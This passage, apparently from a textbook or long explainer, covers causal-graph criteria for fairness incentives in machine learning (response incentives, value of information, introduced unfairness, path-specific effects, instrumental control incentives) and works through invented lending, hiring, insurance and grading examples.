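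Much of the labelling therefore falls to the institution that uses the model, which has an interest in calling its own paths fair. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that a lender should publish a commitment to a labelled graph before it makes any decisions, and attach a signed record of that graph to each decision. The lender could still choose bad labels, but it couldn't change them unnoticed after a complaint. For their test on synthetic loan applicants, two experts independently decided which arrows belonged in the graph and which were admissible. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.81 on the arrows and 0.74 on admissibility.

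## When does training reward a model for responding to a protected attribute?

By the ancestor lemma, both race and gender could make the predicted grade in the university example counterfactually unfair, since each has a directed path to it. But marking women down would not make the model more accurate, because gender makes no difference to grades in this cohort. Predicting different grades for students of different races, based on their schools, does make it more accurate. Training therefore pushes the model towards unfairness by race but not by gender.

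### The definition

Carey and colleagues extend their example of the lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. She wants her students to do well in a test. Of three factors, only the number of graduate students in the class should affect her decision, because she knows it and it helps her predict attendance. Knowing which students will be ill that day would also help, but she can't find out in time. She does know what the reviewers thought of her latest paper, but that has no bearing on the test.

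A response incentive formalises this. Let $D$ be the decision and let $D_x$ be the decision that the same policy would make if we set the variable $X$ to $x$. The policy responds to $X$ if there is some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the model's random terms for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

$X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

A setting of the random terms corresponds to a particular applicant in particular circumstances, so the definition is met if the prediction changes for even one applicant, however small the change.

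Gender has a response incentive only if every optimal model responds to it, so there is no such incentive if a model that ignores gender does as well as the best model that uses it. For example, the university might score its model by absolute error, and half the applicants of each gender from some school might go on to get 65 and the other half 75. Predicting 66 for the women and 74 for the men is then as accurate as predicting 70 for everyone.

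### The test on the graph

Everitt and colleagues give a test that needs only the graph. It begins by sorting the system's observations into those that could help it score better and those that could not. An observation $W$ is requisite if it is not d-separated from the utility, given the decision and all the other observations:

$$W \not\perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \{D\} \cup \mathbf{Pa}^D \setminus \{W\}.$$

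Here $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ are the observations, and $\mathbf{U}^D$ are the utility nodes downstream of the decision, the only ones the system can influence. We treat the decision as known because the test is for information that could help in choosing the prediction. If we didn't, every input that changed the prediction would be informative about accuracy simply because it changed the prediction.

The procedure is then:

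1. Check whether each observation is requisite.
2. Delete the information links from all the observations that are not. What remains is the minimal reduction of the graph.
3. Look for a directed path from the attribute to the decision in the minimal reduction. The graph admits a response incentive on the attribute if and only if there is one.

The university's model has two observations, gender and high school. Two paths connect gender to accuracy. The path gender → predicted grade → accuracy is a chain through the prediction, which we are treating as known, so it is blocked. The other path is

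gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy.

Knowing the prediction opens this path, but also knowing the school closes it. So gender is not requisite, and we delete its link.

High school has the path high school → education → grade → accuracy, and the model observes neither education nor grade, so high school is requisite and keeps its link to the prediction. In the minimal reduction, race still has a directed path to the prediction, but gender does not. The ancestor lemma could not distinguish the two attributes in the original graph because it ignores whether an input is useful.

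### Why the test works

Suppose that the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to the decision. Then no observation that $X$ affects can be requisite, because a requisite one would have kept its link and completed a path. Given its other observations, the system doesn't need those that $X$ affects to find the decision that will score best, so it can ignore them all and still be optimal. A policy that ignores them doesn't respond to $X$, because $X$ can affect the decision only through them. One such optimal policy is enough to rule out a response incentive. This half of the result, soundness, means that we can rely on a negative finding if the graph is right.

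We checked the observations one at a time but then ignored several together, which could leave a gap in the argument. Suppose an application form gives both the name of the applicant's school and its official code number. Each is useless to somebody who has the other, so if we judged redundancy from data, we might discard both, and the model would do worse. Under the graph test, both count as requisite. The name and the code are both effects of the school, which is not an input in this version, so each still has an open path through the school to the grade. Carey and colleagues close the gap in general with a property of d-separation: if each of two sets of nodes is d-separated from a third set once we know the other, then the two together are d-separated from the third.

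The other half, completeness, says that whenever the directed path exists, at least one model with that graph has a response incentive on $X$. The proof constructs one. In the simplest case, $X$ affects an observation $W$, and $W$ carries information about a fair coin $Z$ that comes up 1 or −1. The decision can be −1, 0 or 1, and

$$X = 1, \qquad W = X \times Z, \qquad U = D \times Z.$$

The system scores 1 if its decision matches the coin and −1 if it chooses the opposite. Since $X$ is 1, $W$ equals the coin, and a policy that copies $W$ always scores 1. No policy can do better, so every optimal policy averages 1.

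If $X$ is set to 0, $W$ becomes 0 however the coin lands, and the system loses its only information about the coin. Its decisions then score 0 on average instead of 1, so they can't all be the same as before. Every optimal policy must therefore change some decision when $X$ changes, which means there is a response incentive on $X$.

The construction is more complicated if the open path from $W$ to the utility runs through a collider. In that case, $W$ holds one coin, and a second observation holds the product of that coin and the coin that determines the score. Neither observation helps on its own, but multiplying them recovers the coin that determines the score. The full proof also handles paths that cross by giving each variable a separate component for each path, so that the signals don't interfere.

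Completeness means that any test that used only the graph and ruled out more incentives would sometimes be wrong. The coin model is highly artificial, so completeness doesn't show that the incentive is likely. For example, race would have no response incentive if every school led to the same expected grade.

### From response incentives to unfairness

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a protected attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. The result is not obvious, because a policy can respond to race and still be counterfactually fair. Suppose a college tosses a coin for each applicant, admitting members of one racial group on heads and everyone else on tails. If an applicant had been on the other side of that divide, the same toss would have led to the opposite decision. The policy is still counterfactually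 fair, because the applicant's chance of admission would have been one half either way, and counterfactual fairness concerns only that chance.

The proof shows that any optimal policy that is counterfactually fair but random can be replaced by an optimal policy that doesn't respond to race. In each situation, the new policy takes the decisions the old one might make and always chooses the first in some fixed order. The new policy is also optimal, because an optimal policy randomises only between equally good decisions. And because the old policy was fair, changing someone's race doesn't change the set of possible decisions, so it doesn't change the new policy's choice. In the coin example, the new policy might reject everybody, which is optimal because the college could only have been indifferent between admitting and rejecting each applicant. So if any optimal policy is counterfactually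 fair, some optimal policy doesn't respond to race at all, and there is no response incentive. The converse holds because a policy that never responds to race is counterfactually fair.

If the attribute has no response incentive, the theorem guarantees only that a fair optimal model exists. Training might still produce an unfair one, such as the model that predicted 66 for women and 74 for men, but the developer can require fairness without losing any accuracy. If there is a response incentive, the most accurate models are all unfair, so the developer has to give up some accuracy or change the set-up for a fair model.

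### What the incentive is worth

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the cohort consists of two racial groups of equal size, and every high school is either strong or weak. In group A, 70% of students attend a strong school, compared with 40% in group B. The expected university grade is 70 for students from strong schools and 60 for students from weak ones, regardless of race or gender.

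If the university trains its model to minimise squared error, the best prediction is the average grade of students with the same inputs. That is 70 for a strong school and 60 for a weak one, with gender ignored. The average predictions for the two groups are

$$0.7 \times 70 + 0.3 \times 60 = 67 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.4 \times 70 + 0.6 \times 60 = 64,$$

a gap of 3 points. Only one policy is optimal here, so every optimal model has this gap.

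The 3-point difference is an average across applicants. Changing an applicant's race either changes the kind of school they attend, which moves their prediction by 10 points, or has no effect. For the averages to differ by 3 points, race must change the kind of school attended by at least 30% of applicants. Among group B students at weak schools, at least half would have gone to a strong school had they been in group A. We can't identify these students from the data, but if the graph is right, the two attendance rates imply that they exist.

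The university could remove the school from the model's inputs. Gender would then be the only observation, and it still isn't requisite, so the minimal reduction would have no arrows into the decision at all. The response incentive on race disappears. The best prediction becomes 65.5 for everybody, which is 4.5 points too low on average for the 55% of students from strong schools and 5.5 too high for the rest. The mean squared error rises by

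$$0.55 \times 4.5^2 + 0.45 \times 5.5^2 = 24.75.$$

If grades within each kind of school have a standard deviation of 8, the mean squared error rises from 64 to 88.75, and the typical error (its square root) from 8 to about 9.4. That is a large loss of accuracy for removing a 3-point gap. Most of the loss is unrelated to race, because strong and weak schools both have students from each group, and the model can no longer distinguish strong-school students from weak-school students in either group.

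### Would it help to know the attribute?

Another way to investigate a model's interest in race is to ask whether it would do better if it knew each applicant's race. A variable $X$ has value of information if the best achievable score is higher when the system observes $X$ than when it doesn't:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}] \text{ with } X \to D \;>\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}] \text{ without } X \to D.$$

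The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, which the system couldn't observe before deciding. The graph test is to draw an information link from $X$ to the decision, if there isn't one already, and check whether $X$ is a requisite observation. Decision analysts had used criteria of this kind since around 2000, and Everitt and colleagues proved that this one is complete.

We might expect a system to respond to whatever it would find valuable to know, but value of information and response incentives often come apart. Suppose that some students at each kind of school are taught better than others, which moves their expected grades 4 points up or down with equal probability. Learning a student's education would then reduce the mean squared error by 4² = 16. With gender and high school as the model's inputs, all four combinations occur:

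| Variable | Reduction in mean squared error from observing it | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 24.75 | Yes |
| Education | 16 | No |
| Race | 0 | Yes |
| Gender | 0 | No |

Knowing a student's education would improve the prediction, but the model doesn't observe education or anything it affects, so changing a student's education can't change the prediction. Race affects the prediction through the school, but knowing a student's race wouldn't improve the prediction if the model already uses the school.

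Value of information also depends on the other inputs. The groups' average grades are 67 and 64, so if the university removes the school, a model that knew a student's race could predict that group's average. This would reduce the mean squared error by 1.5² = 2.25. Removing the school therefore gives race value of information but removes its response incentive.

### Should we require both?

Carey and colleagues apply both tests to a classifier that is given a driver's address and marital status and predicts how likely the driver is to have a car accident. In their hypothetical graph, race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents get recorded, though not how many happen. Age affects the number of accidents, but the classifier isn't given the driver's age. Marital status affects neither where people live nor how many accidents they have.

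Age has no response incentive because no directed path leads from it to the prediction. Marital status has none because it is not requisite. Race has a response incentive through address, but it has no value of information, since it adds no information about recorded accidents once the classifier has the address. Age is the only one of the three protected attributes that has value of information.

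Carey and colleagues suggest that an incentive counts as unfair only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. Under this rule, the accident classifier has no unfair incentives. They built on a 2019 argument by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues that a classifier with no incentive to infer a protected attribute has no incentive for disparate treatment of people with that attribute. Path-specific fairness requires somebody to decide by hand which paths are fair, and the combined rule was meant to avoid this.

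The combined rule has some merit because it can distinguish between two reasons for using an address. People often object to the use of addresses because an address can stand in for race. An insurer that charges more in one district because its roads are dangerous seems to be doing something different from one that charges more because it has inferred the race of the people who live there. If address affects accidents in its own right and nothing else connects race to accidents, race doesn't help predict them once the address is known. If address matters only as a clue to race, race itself would be a better input, so it has value of information.

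Another invented example shows where the rule goes wrong. Suppose a city's drivers belong to two racial groups of equal size. In group A, 80% live in the north of the city and 20% in the south, and in group B the proportions are reversed. The classifier is trained to predict each driver's chance of having a recorded accident by minimising squared error.

In the first case, the chance depends only on the district, and is 10% in the north and 20% in the south. In the second, the district makes no difference, but the police are more likely to record accidents by drivers who look as if they belong to group B. For simplicity, appearance matches race exactly, so the chance is 10% for group A and 20% for group B. A classifier that observes only the district will predict 12% in the north and 18% in the south. The third case is the same as the second, except that the classifier also has a photograph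 of each driver, which shows how they look to the police.

| Recorded accidents depend on | Inputs | Average prediction, group A and group B | Gap | Response incentive on race | Value of information for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | District | 12% and 18% | 6 points | Yes | No |
| Appearance | District | 13.2% and 16.8% | 3.6 points | Yes | Yes |
| Appearance | District and photograph | 10% and 20% | 10 points | Yes | No |

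Under the combined rule, only the second case has an unfair incentive, and it has the smallest gap. The third case is clearly worse, because the classifier scores people by their appearance. But the photograph already contains everything about race that helps to predict recorded accidents, so knowing a driver's race would not improve the classifier's predictions. A developer whose system failed the combined test could therefore pass it by adding a closer proxy for race to the inputs.

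The first case is also harder to excuse than it looks, because in Carey and colleagues' graph, address affects the recording of accidents but not the accidents themselves. Group B drivers drive no worse, but they get worse scores because of where accidents are recorded. We might well accept the gap if it came from dangerous roads instead, but race would have no value of information in either case.

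The relevant part of the graph has the same shape in the first and third cases. Race affects something that the classifier observes, which in turn affects recorded accidents. Address and skin colour occupy the same position and differ in what the nodes mean. A test that uses only the arrows therefore cannot allow the use of address and rule out the use of skin colour, so somebody still has to label the paths. The combined rule is better understood as a test for one particular wrong, which is using an input as a substitute for a protected attribute that the system lacks. A response incentive is the more cautious warning sign because it is present in all three cases, but it will also flag uses of an address that most people would accept. A version restricted to the paths that people object to would fit the problem better, and Carey and colleagues left that to future work.

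## Why can a model trained on fair labels make unfair predictions?

The university's model predicts a 3-point gap between racial groups, which matches the gap in the students' actual grades. The model is therefore reproducing a gap that was already in its labels, the outcomes it learns to predict. Other models widen the gap in their labels, or create one where the labels have none. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) calls both effects introduced unfairness and works out which graphs and training objectives reward it.

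A perfectly accurate model can't introduce unfairness, because its predictions equal the labels. Whether a model introduces unfairness therefore depends on what its inputs leave uncertain about the labels, and on which guesses the training objective rewards under that uncertainty.

### Measuring the gap a model adds

Let $Y$ be the label, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ two groups. The introduced total variation is the gap between the groups' average predictions minus the gap between their average labels, both in absolute value:

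$$\mathrm{ITV} = \big|\mathbb{E}(\hat{Y} \mid a_1) - \mathbb{E}(\hat{Y} \mid a_0)\big| - \big|\mathbb{E}(Y \mid a_1) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid a_0)\big|.$$

A positive value means that the model widens the gap, and a negative value means that it narrows it.

Ashurst and colleagues give the example of an employer who predicts whether applicants will pass a hiring test, knowing only whether their degree is in maths or statistics. 80% of the men studied maths and 20% studied statistics, and the proportions are reversed for the women. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so 50.6% of the men and 49.4% of the women pass, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

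If the employer trains the model on squared error, the best prediction is the pass rate for each degree, 0.51 or 0.49. The average prediction is 0.506 for men and 0.494 for women, so the model adds nothing to the gap. Under zero-one loss, which counts wrong yes-or-no answers, the best model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women. This gap is 0.6, and the model introduced 0.588 of it.

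The two versions use the same applicants, labels and input, and differ only in the loss function (the formula that scores predictions against labels). The yes-or-no model has the larger gap but is right only 51% of the time, while a model that predicted a pass for everybody would be right 50% of the time and have no gap.

### What the graph can rule out

Ashurst and colleagues prove that a graph admits an incentive for introduced variation if and only if some requisite observation is d-connected to the protected attribute without conditioning on anything. If no requisite observation is d-connected to it, an optimal model can use only the requisite observations, and its average prediction will be the same in every group. Any d-connection is enough, including one through a shared cause, so this criterion is broader than the one for response incentives, which requires a directed path from the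 attribute.

They prove the converse by constructing examples. One of them can be recast as a lending case, here with different numbers. Suppose that 40% of applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan. In group A, an applicant's credit file shows whether they would repay, but in group B every file is blank. Under zero-one loss, the best guess for a blank file is that the applicant won't repay. The model therefore predicts repayment for 40% of group A and nobody in group B, although the groups are equally likely to repay. Under squared error, it would predict 0.4 for each blank file, so the average prediction would be 0.4 in both groups.

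For some loss functions, including squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for models that output probabilities), the best prediction is the expected label given the inputs. With these losses, a graph admits introduced variation only if two further conditions hold: the protected attribute is not an input, and it is still d-connected to the utility given the inputs. Together, these conditions are the graph test for whether the attribute has value of information.

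The reason takes one line of algebra. Let $X$ be the inputs. If the attribute is among them, or adds nothing to them, then $\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid X, a)$ for the members of any group $a$. Averaging the predictions over that group gives

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat{Y} \mid a) = \mathbb{E}\big(\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X, a) \mid a\big) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid a),$$

so each group's average prediction equals its average label.

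In the hiring example, gender adds no information once we know the degree, so squared error introduced no gap. Race has value of information in only one version of the accident classifier, where the police record accidents based on drivers' appearance and the classifier is given only the drivers' district. The graph for that version therefore allows introduced variation, even under squared error. However, the gap in that version shrinks from 10 points in the labels to 3.6 in the predictions.

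Ashurst and colleagues generated random models to see how often introduced variation occurs when a graph allows it. They used PyCID, a Python library for causal influence diagrams, and gave each model six nodes and randomly drawn probabilities. Of 1,000 models that met the criterion for arbitrary losses, 20% had introduced variation above 0.01 under zero-one loss. Of another 1,000 that met the stricter criterion, 16% had it under a loss that is minimised by predicting the expected label. Larger or denser graphs gave similar results.

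Ashurst and colleagues describe this as a large proportion. It shows that introduced variation can arise without a specially built example, but about four in five of the flagged models stayed below the threshold. Random probabilities are also a poor guide to real applicants, so the percentages don't measure how common the problem is in practice.

### Does it help to give the model the protected attribute?

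It follows from the algebra that training never rewards introduced variation if the protected attribute is an input and the loss is minimised by predicting the expected label. This goes against the intuition behind fairness through unawareness. In the linear example of the red-car insurer, accident risk did not differ by race, but the predictions did until race became an input. Ashurst and colleagues show that the result also holds when the relationships are nonlinear.

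Their own example is a music course with a final test that is fair to both genders and an initial test that is not. Half the men and half the women have high musical aptitude. On the final test, 95% of high-aptitude students pass and 5% of the others. On the initial test, every high-aptitude man passes but only 90% of high-aptitude women do, along with 5% of low-aptitude students of either gender. A model trained on squared error predicts the final result from the initial one. The stated assumptions give these predictions:

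| Students | Prediction without gender | Prediction with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Women who pass | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Men who fail | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Women who fail | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Average for women | 0.480 | 0.500 |

(The paper's own table appears to give 0.01 for men who fail, but that would leave a gap of 0.019 between the averages. Since every high-aptitude man passes the initial test, a man who fails must have low aptitude, and his chance of passing the final test is 0.05.)

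When gender is not an input, the model introduces a gap of 0.04 between its predictions for men and women, even though both do equally well on the final test. It cannot distinguish a woman who failed the initial test despite her aptitude from a man who failed because he has little aptitude. Adding gender as an input removes the gap because the same initial test result can then lead to different predictions for men and women.

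Using gender lowers the predictions for some people. Predictions for men who failed drop from 0.095 to 0.05, and those for women who passed drop from 0.905 to 0.903. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that high-aptitude women who passed may find this unfair. Even a drop of 0.002 could matter a great deal if a school ranks people by their predictions. For example, a school might have places for a quarter of all applicants. If the model doesn't use gender, everyone who passed is tied, and if the school draws lots among them, about 52.5% of places go to men. If the model uses gender, every man who passed ranks just above every woman who passed. Those men make up 26% of applicants, so they take every place.

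Whether adding gender as an input helps also depends on the loss function. Under zero-one loss, the best model predicts that everyone who passed the initial test will pass the final one, so the gap is 0.05 with or without gender. When adding gender does change the predictions, there may be a legal obstacle, because a man and a woman with the same test result get different predictions, which is close to what the disparate-treatment doctrine forbids.

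Other work supports the case against simply leaving the attribute out. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) shows that dropping a protected attribute before training increases the influence of the features associated with it. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data. Their unrestricted model was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% for a model restricted so that race had almost no direct effect and 64.0% for a model without race.

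*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports the opposite on synthetic loan data, where leaving out the attribute worked better than explicit fairness interventions. It cautions that real data may contain stronger proxies, and it attributes part of the result to interventions that adjust approval thresholds, a different remedy from training with the attribute as an input.

Many developers don't have data on the protected attribute and might consider guessing it from their other inputs. The guess adds no information to those inputs, so it can't remove the incentive for unfairness. It is also an unsafe basis for an audit. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that predictions can be independent of the guessed attribute and still depend on the real one.

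### Turning predictions into decisions

The employer in the hiring example could train on squared error, get predictions of 0.51 and 0.49, and then accept everyone with a prediction above 0.5. The gap would be 0.6 again, because the cut-off leads to the same decisions as zero-one loss. Ashurst and colleagues suggest accepting each applicant with a probability equal to their prediction, which keeps the gap at 0.012. They also point out that some decisions, such as how much an insurer pays out, need no cut-off.

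*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves that rules which decide each case independently, such as a separate lottery for each applicant, are Pareto dominated when we care about both accuracy and the overall distribution of decisions. Deciding all the cases together can do better. The paper also shows that cut-offs can create bias even when the underlying probabilities are unbiased, and relates the size of the bias to the uncertainty of those probabilities, which is near its maximum for predictions of 0.51 and 0.49.

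In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) measure how much of a gap comes from the cut-off along each causal path. For each person, they subtract the predicted probability from the final yes-or-no decision. Under the standard fairness model, if the prediction uses the protected attribute and all the mediators and confounders, the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the predicted probabilities equal those in the real outcomes, so any remaining effect in the decisions comes from the cut-off. In the hiring example, where gender acts only through degree, 0.012 of the 0.6 indirect effect comes from the outcomes and 0.588 from the cut-off.

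They propose that discrimination law should treat these two parts separately. Under "weak business necessity", an employer who shows that degree is relevant to the job may reproduce the 0.012 but not add to it. Under "strong business necessity", the whole 0.6 is allowed. Courts that accept a path as job-related have so far had little reason to specify which standard they mean, but the difference can be very large when an employer replaces human judgement with a cut-off.

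Plecko and Bareinboim also found effects of this kind in real data. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, race had no statistically significant direct effect on whether people reoffended, but it did have one on the COMPAS tool's predictions. According to Nabi and Shpitser, the tool doesn't take race as an input, so the effect presumably passes through information missing from Plecko and Bareinboim's graph. Another example applied a rule to data from a Boston hospital, choosing the half of intensive-care patients at highest risk for the most acute care. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely than white patients to be chosen, while the indirect and spurious effects made them more likely. The cut-off contributed to each of these effects.

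### Would standard fairness tests detect it?

Separation and sufficiency are two common statistical tests that compare predictions with labels and need no causal graph. Separation requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same label. Sufficiency requires labels to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same prediction.

The yes-or-no hiring model satisfies sufficiency, since 51% of both the men and the women it predicts will pass do pass, yet it makes the gap fifty times wider. Sufficiency is therefore too lenient a test for introduced variation. Separation is too strict, because although the yes-or-no model violates it, so does the squared-error model, which adds nothing to the gap.

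Ashurst and colleagues prove that separation rules out introduced variation when labels are yes or no and predictions lie between 0 and 1. Under separation, the gap in predictions between groups equals the gap in labels multiplied by the difference in average prediction between people with positive and negative labels. That difference can't exceed 1, so the gap in predictions can't be larger than the gap in labels. By the same argument with labels and predictions exchanged, a yes-or-no model that satisfies sufficiency can't make the gap in predictions smaller than the gap in labels.

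For variables with more than two values, they use mutual information $I$, which measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(\hat{Y}; A) - I(Y; A) = I(\hat{Y}; A \mid Y) - I(Y; A \mid \hat{Y}).$$

The left side is the information about the attribute that the model adds. The right side is how much the model violates separation minus how much it violates sufficiency. But this measure doesn't depend on the size of the predictions. Both hiring models reveal an applicant's degree, so both add about 0.28 bits of information about gender, although one adds 0.588 to the gap and the other adds nothing.

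### A fair path can carry an unfair effect

Looking only at the total effect can also miss an effect that has moved from one causal path to another. Suppose a company trains a model to imitate human reviewers who score job applicants. Maths and statistics degrees are equally valuable for the job, and the reviewers give 5 points for either. They also unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Half the applicants are men, 80% of the mathematicians are men, and 80% of the statisticians are women.

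The model sees only the degree. Under squared error, its best prediction is the average score for that degree:

$$0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 4 = 5.6 \text{ for maths}, \qquad 0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 4 = 4.4 \text{ for statistics}.$$

The model penalises statistics because more women study it, even though gender has no effect on the reviewers' scores through degree. Somebody who looked only at the path gender → degree → prediction might still approve it, since degree is a reasonable thing to consider.

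The path-specific introduced effect makes this comparison. For a chosen set of paths $\mathcal{P}$,

$$\mathrm{PSIE}_{\mathcal{P}} = \big|\mathrm{PSE}_{\mathcal{P}}(\hat{Y})\big| - \big|\mathrm{PSE}_{\mathcal{P}}(Y)\big|,$$

where PSE is the path-specific effect. If we change an applicant's gender only as it affects their degree, their chance of having a maths degree changes by 0.6, and maths is worth 1.2 points more than statistics. The effect on the prediction is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. The effect on the reviewers' scores is 0, so the introduced effect is 0.72.

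The total gap between men and women falls from 2 points in the labels to 0.72 in the predictions, so the introduced total variation is −1.28. The model is an improvement by that measure, even though it lowers the score of a man with a statistics degree from 6 to 4.4 and raises the score of a woman with a maths degree from 4 to 5.6. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) makes the related point that training a model to have no total gap is almost never enough to make it fair by causal measures.

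A model can make unfair predictions even when its labels are fair. Suppose men score higher only because more of them have coding experience, which the job requires. If the model doesn't observe coding experience, it will still use degree as a substitute and underrate statisticians who can code. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) had already warned that methods for preventing discrimination can induce it through features merely associated with the protected attribute.

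A graph admits an introduced effect on the chosen paths if and only if at least one of those paths runs from the attribute to the prediction through a requisite observation, a condition that is easy to meet. Measuring the effect is harder than measuring introduced total variation, because it requires the causal graph and sometimes the exact equations. But it can help the analyst decide whether a variable is a proxy, a decision for which Kilbertus and colleagues gave no method. In this example, degree becomes suspect once we find that the model gives it an effect it never had in the labels.

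### Removing an unfair path

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that causal models let developers suppress the unacceptable effects of a protected attribute and preserve the legitimate ones. There are two main ways to attempt this. Nabi and Shpitser restrict the model during training. They choose the parameters $\alpha$ that make the data $\mathcal{D}$ most likely, subject to limits on the estimated unfair effect $g(\mathcal{D})$:

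$$\max_{\alpha} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}; \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_l \le g(\mathcal{D}) \le \epsilon_u.$$

They tested this on census data about 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000. They treated both the direct effect of sex and any effect through marital status as unfair. In the unrestricted model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times as high if her sex and marital status had been as they would be for a man. Restricting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%.

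Much of that loss arises because the method classifies a new person only by her sex, age and nationality. Her marital status, education and job come from the unfair world, so the method averages over the values they might have in the fair one. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, later rewrote the likelihood so that a single coefficient represents the unfair effect, which makes the restriction simpler to impose. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) also restricts the effects along paths judged unfair.

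Ashurst and colleagues object that restricting an unfair path can push its effect onto a fair one. Suppose the model in the degree example now has gender as an input, and the company forces gender's direct effect to zero. In a linear model, as Nabi and Shpitser note, this is the same as dropping gender from the regression. The best remaining fit is 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics, so part of gender's effect shifts to degree. Averaging over degrees would give every man 5.36 and every woman 4.64, so the gap of 0.72 would remain, now attributed to the supposedly fair path.

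In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) leave the fitted effects unchanged and correct each person's features when the model makes a prediction. The procedure follows the three steps of the counterfactual fairness test, except that it sets the protected attribute to a baseline value only along the unfair paths. If being a woman lowers some feature by 2 points along an unfair path, the correction adds 2 points to that feature for a woman and keeps everything else that distinguishes her from other applicants.

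In the degree example, a model with both gender and degree as inputs learns that gender changes the score and degree doesn't. Setting gender to "man" along the direct path then gives everyone a score of 6, and averaging over both genders gives everyone 5. Neither method shifts the unfair effect of gender onto degree, because the model learns that effect separately before it is removed.

Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on the Berkeley admissions data after adding an artificial direct bias against women. Their corrected predictions were right 67.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a model based only on the fair path through department. On the census data, they reached 80.2% accuracy after 8,000 training steps, compared with 72% from restricting the model. But they don't report in their main results how much of the unfair effect remained, so the models being compared may not be equally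 fair.

The correction works only if the fitted model matches the data. If the model omits an interaction between sex and age, the missing effect ends up in each person's inferred background factors. Those factors then differ by sex, and the correction preserves the difference as if it were an individual trait. Chiappa and Gillam added a training penalty for such differences. On the census data, the penalty greatly reduced the differences, but by 20,000 steps the accuracy of the corrected predictions had fallen to 74.0%, which they describe as no better than a dummy classifier.

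## When does training reward a system for influencing something it should leave alone?

The grade prediction in the university's graph has no effect on the student's actual grade, but the posts a recommender shows can change the user who reads them. We can find out whether training rewards that change by following the paths out of the decision instead of the paths into it.

### Value of control

Decision analysts already had a concept that looks right for this. A variable $X$ has value of control if the system could score higher by also choosing how $X$ behaves:

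$$\max_{\pi,\, g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g}] \;>\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}].$$

Here $g$ is a new equation for $X$ with the same parents as the old one. The system chooses $g$ along with its policy, and $\mathcal{U}_g$ is the score when $X$ follows $g$. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits value of control for $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction, the graph without the links from useless observations, has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node.

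The university's graph admits value of control for race, high school, education and grade, but not for gender, because gender's only directed path to accuracy uses a link that the reduction deletes. A model that could set every student's grade to 65 would predict perfectly, whereas the best real model had a typical error of 8 points. This is not a concern, because the model cannot change anyone's grade.

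The chess program in Carey and colleagues' objection is similar. Its opponent's immediate resignation has value of control because it would win the program the game, even though no move can cause it. An auditor who relied on value of control would flag every such program, and would also flag the recommender because of the user's original opinions, which no post can change.

### The instrumental control incentive

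The missing requirement is that the decision can affect the variable. Instrumental control incentives add it by means of the nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. This is the score the system would get if it acted as it actually does, but $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for some observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ and some alternative $d$,

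$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \;\big|\; \mathbf{pa}^D\big] \neq 0$$

under every optimal policy $\pi^*$. In other words, the decision's effect on $X$ makes a difference to the expected score, even if we leave all the decision's other effects as they are.

A graph admits this incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. We don't need the minimal reduction this time, because a path out of the decision can't use an information link without looping back to the decision.

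To prove that the test is sound, suppose there is no such path. Then either the decision doesn't reach $X$, or $X$ doesn't reach any utility node. If the decision doesn't reach $X$, then $X_d$ is the value $X$ had anyway. If $X$ doesn't reach a utility node, we can set $X$ to any value without changing the score. In both cases, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$ for every setting of the random terms and under any policy.

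To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues take any graph that has the path and build a model with the incentive. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which scores 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0, and the score would be 0. This proof is much simpler than the one for response incentives, because the system doesn't have to learn anything from its observations.

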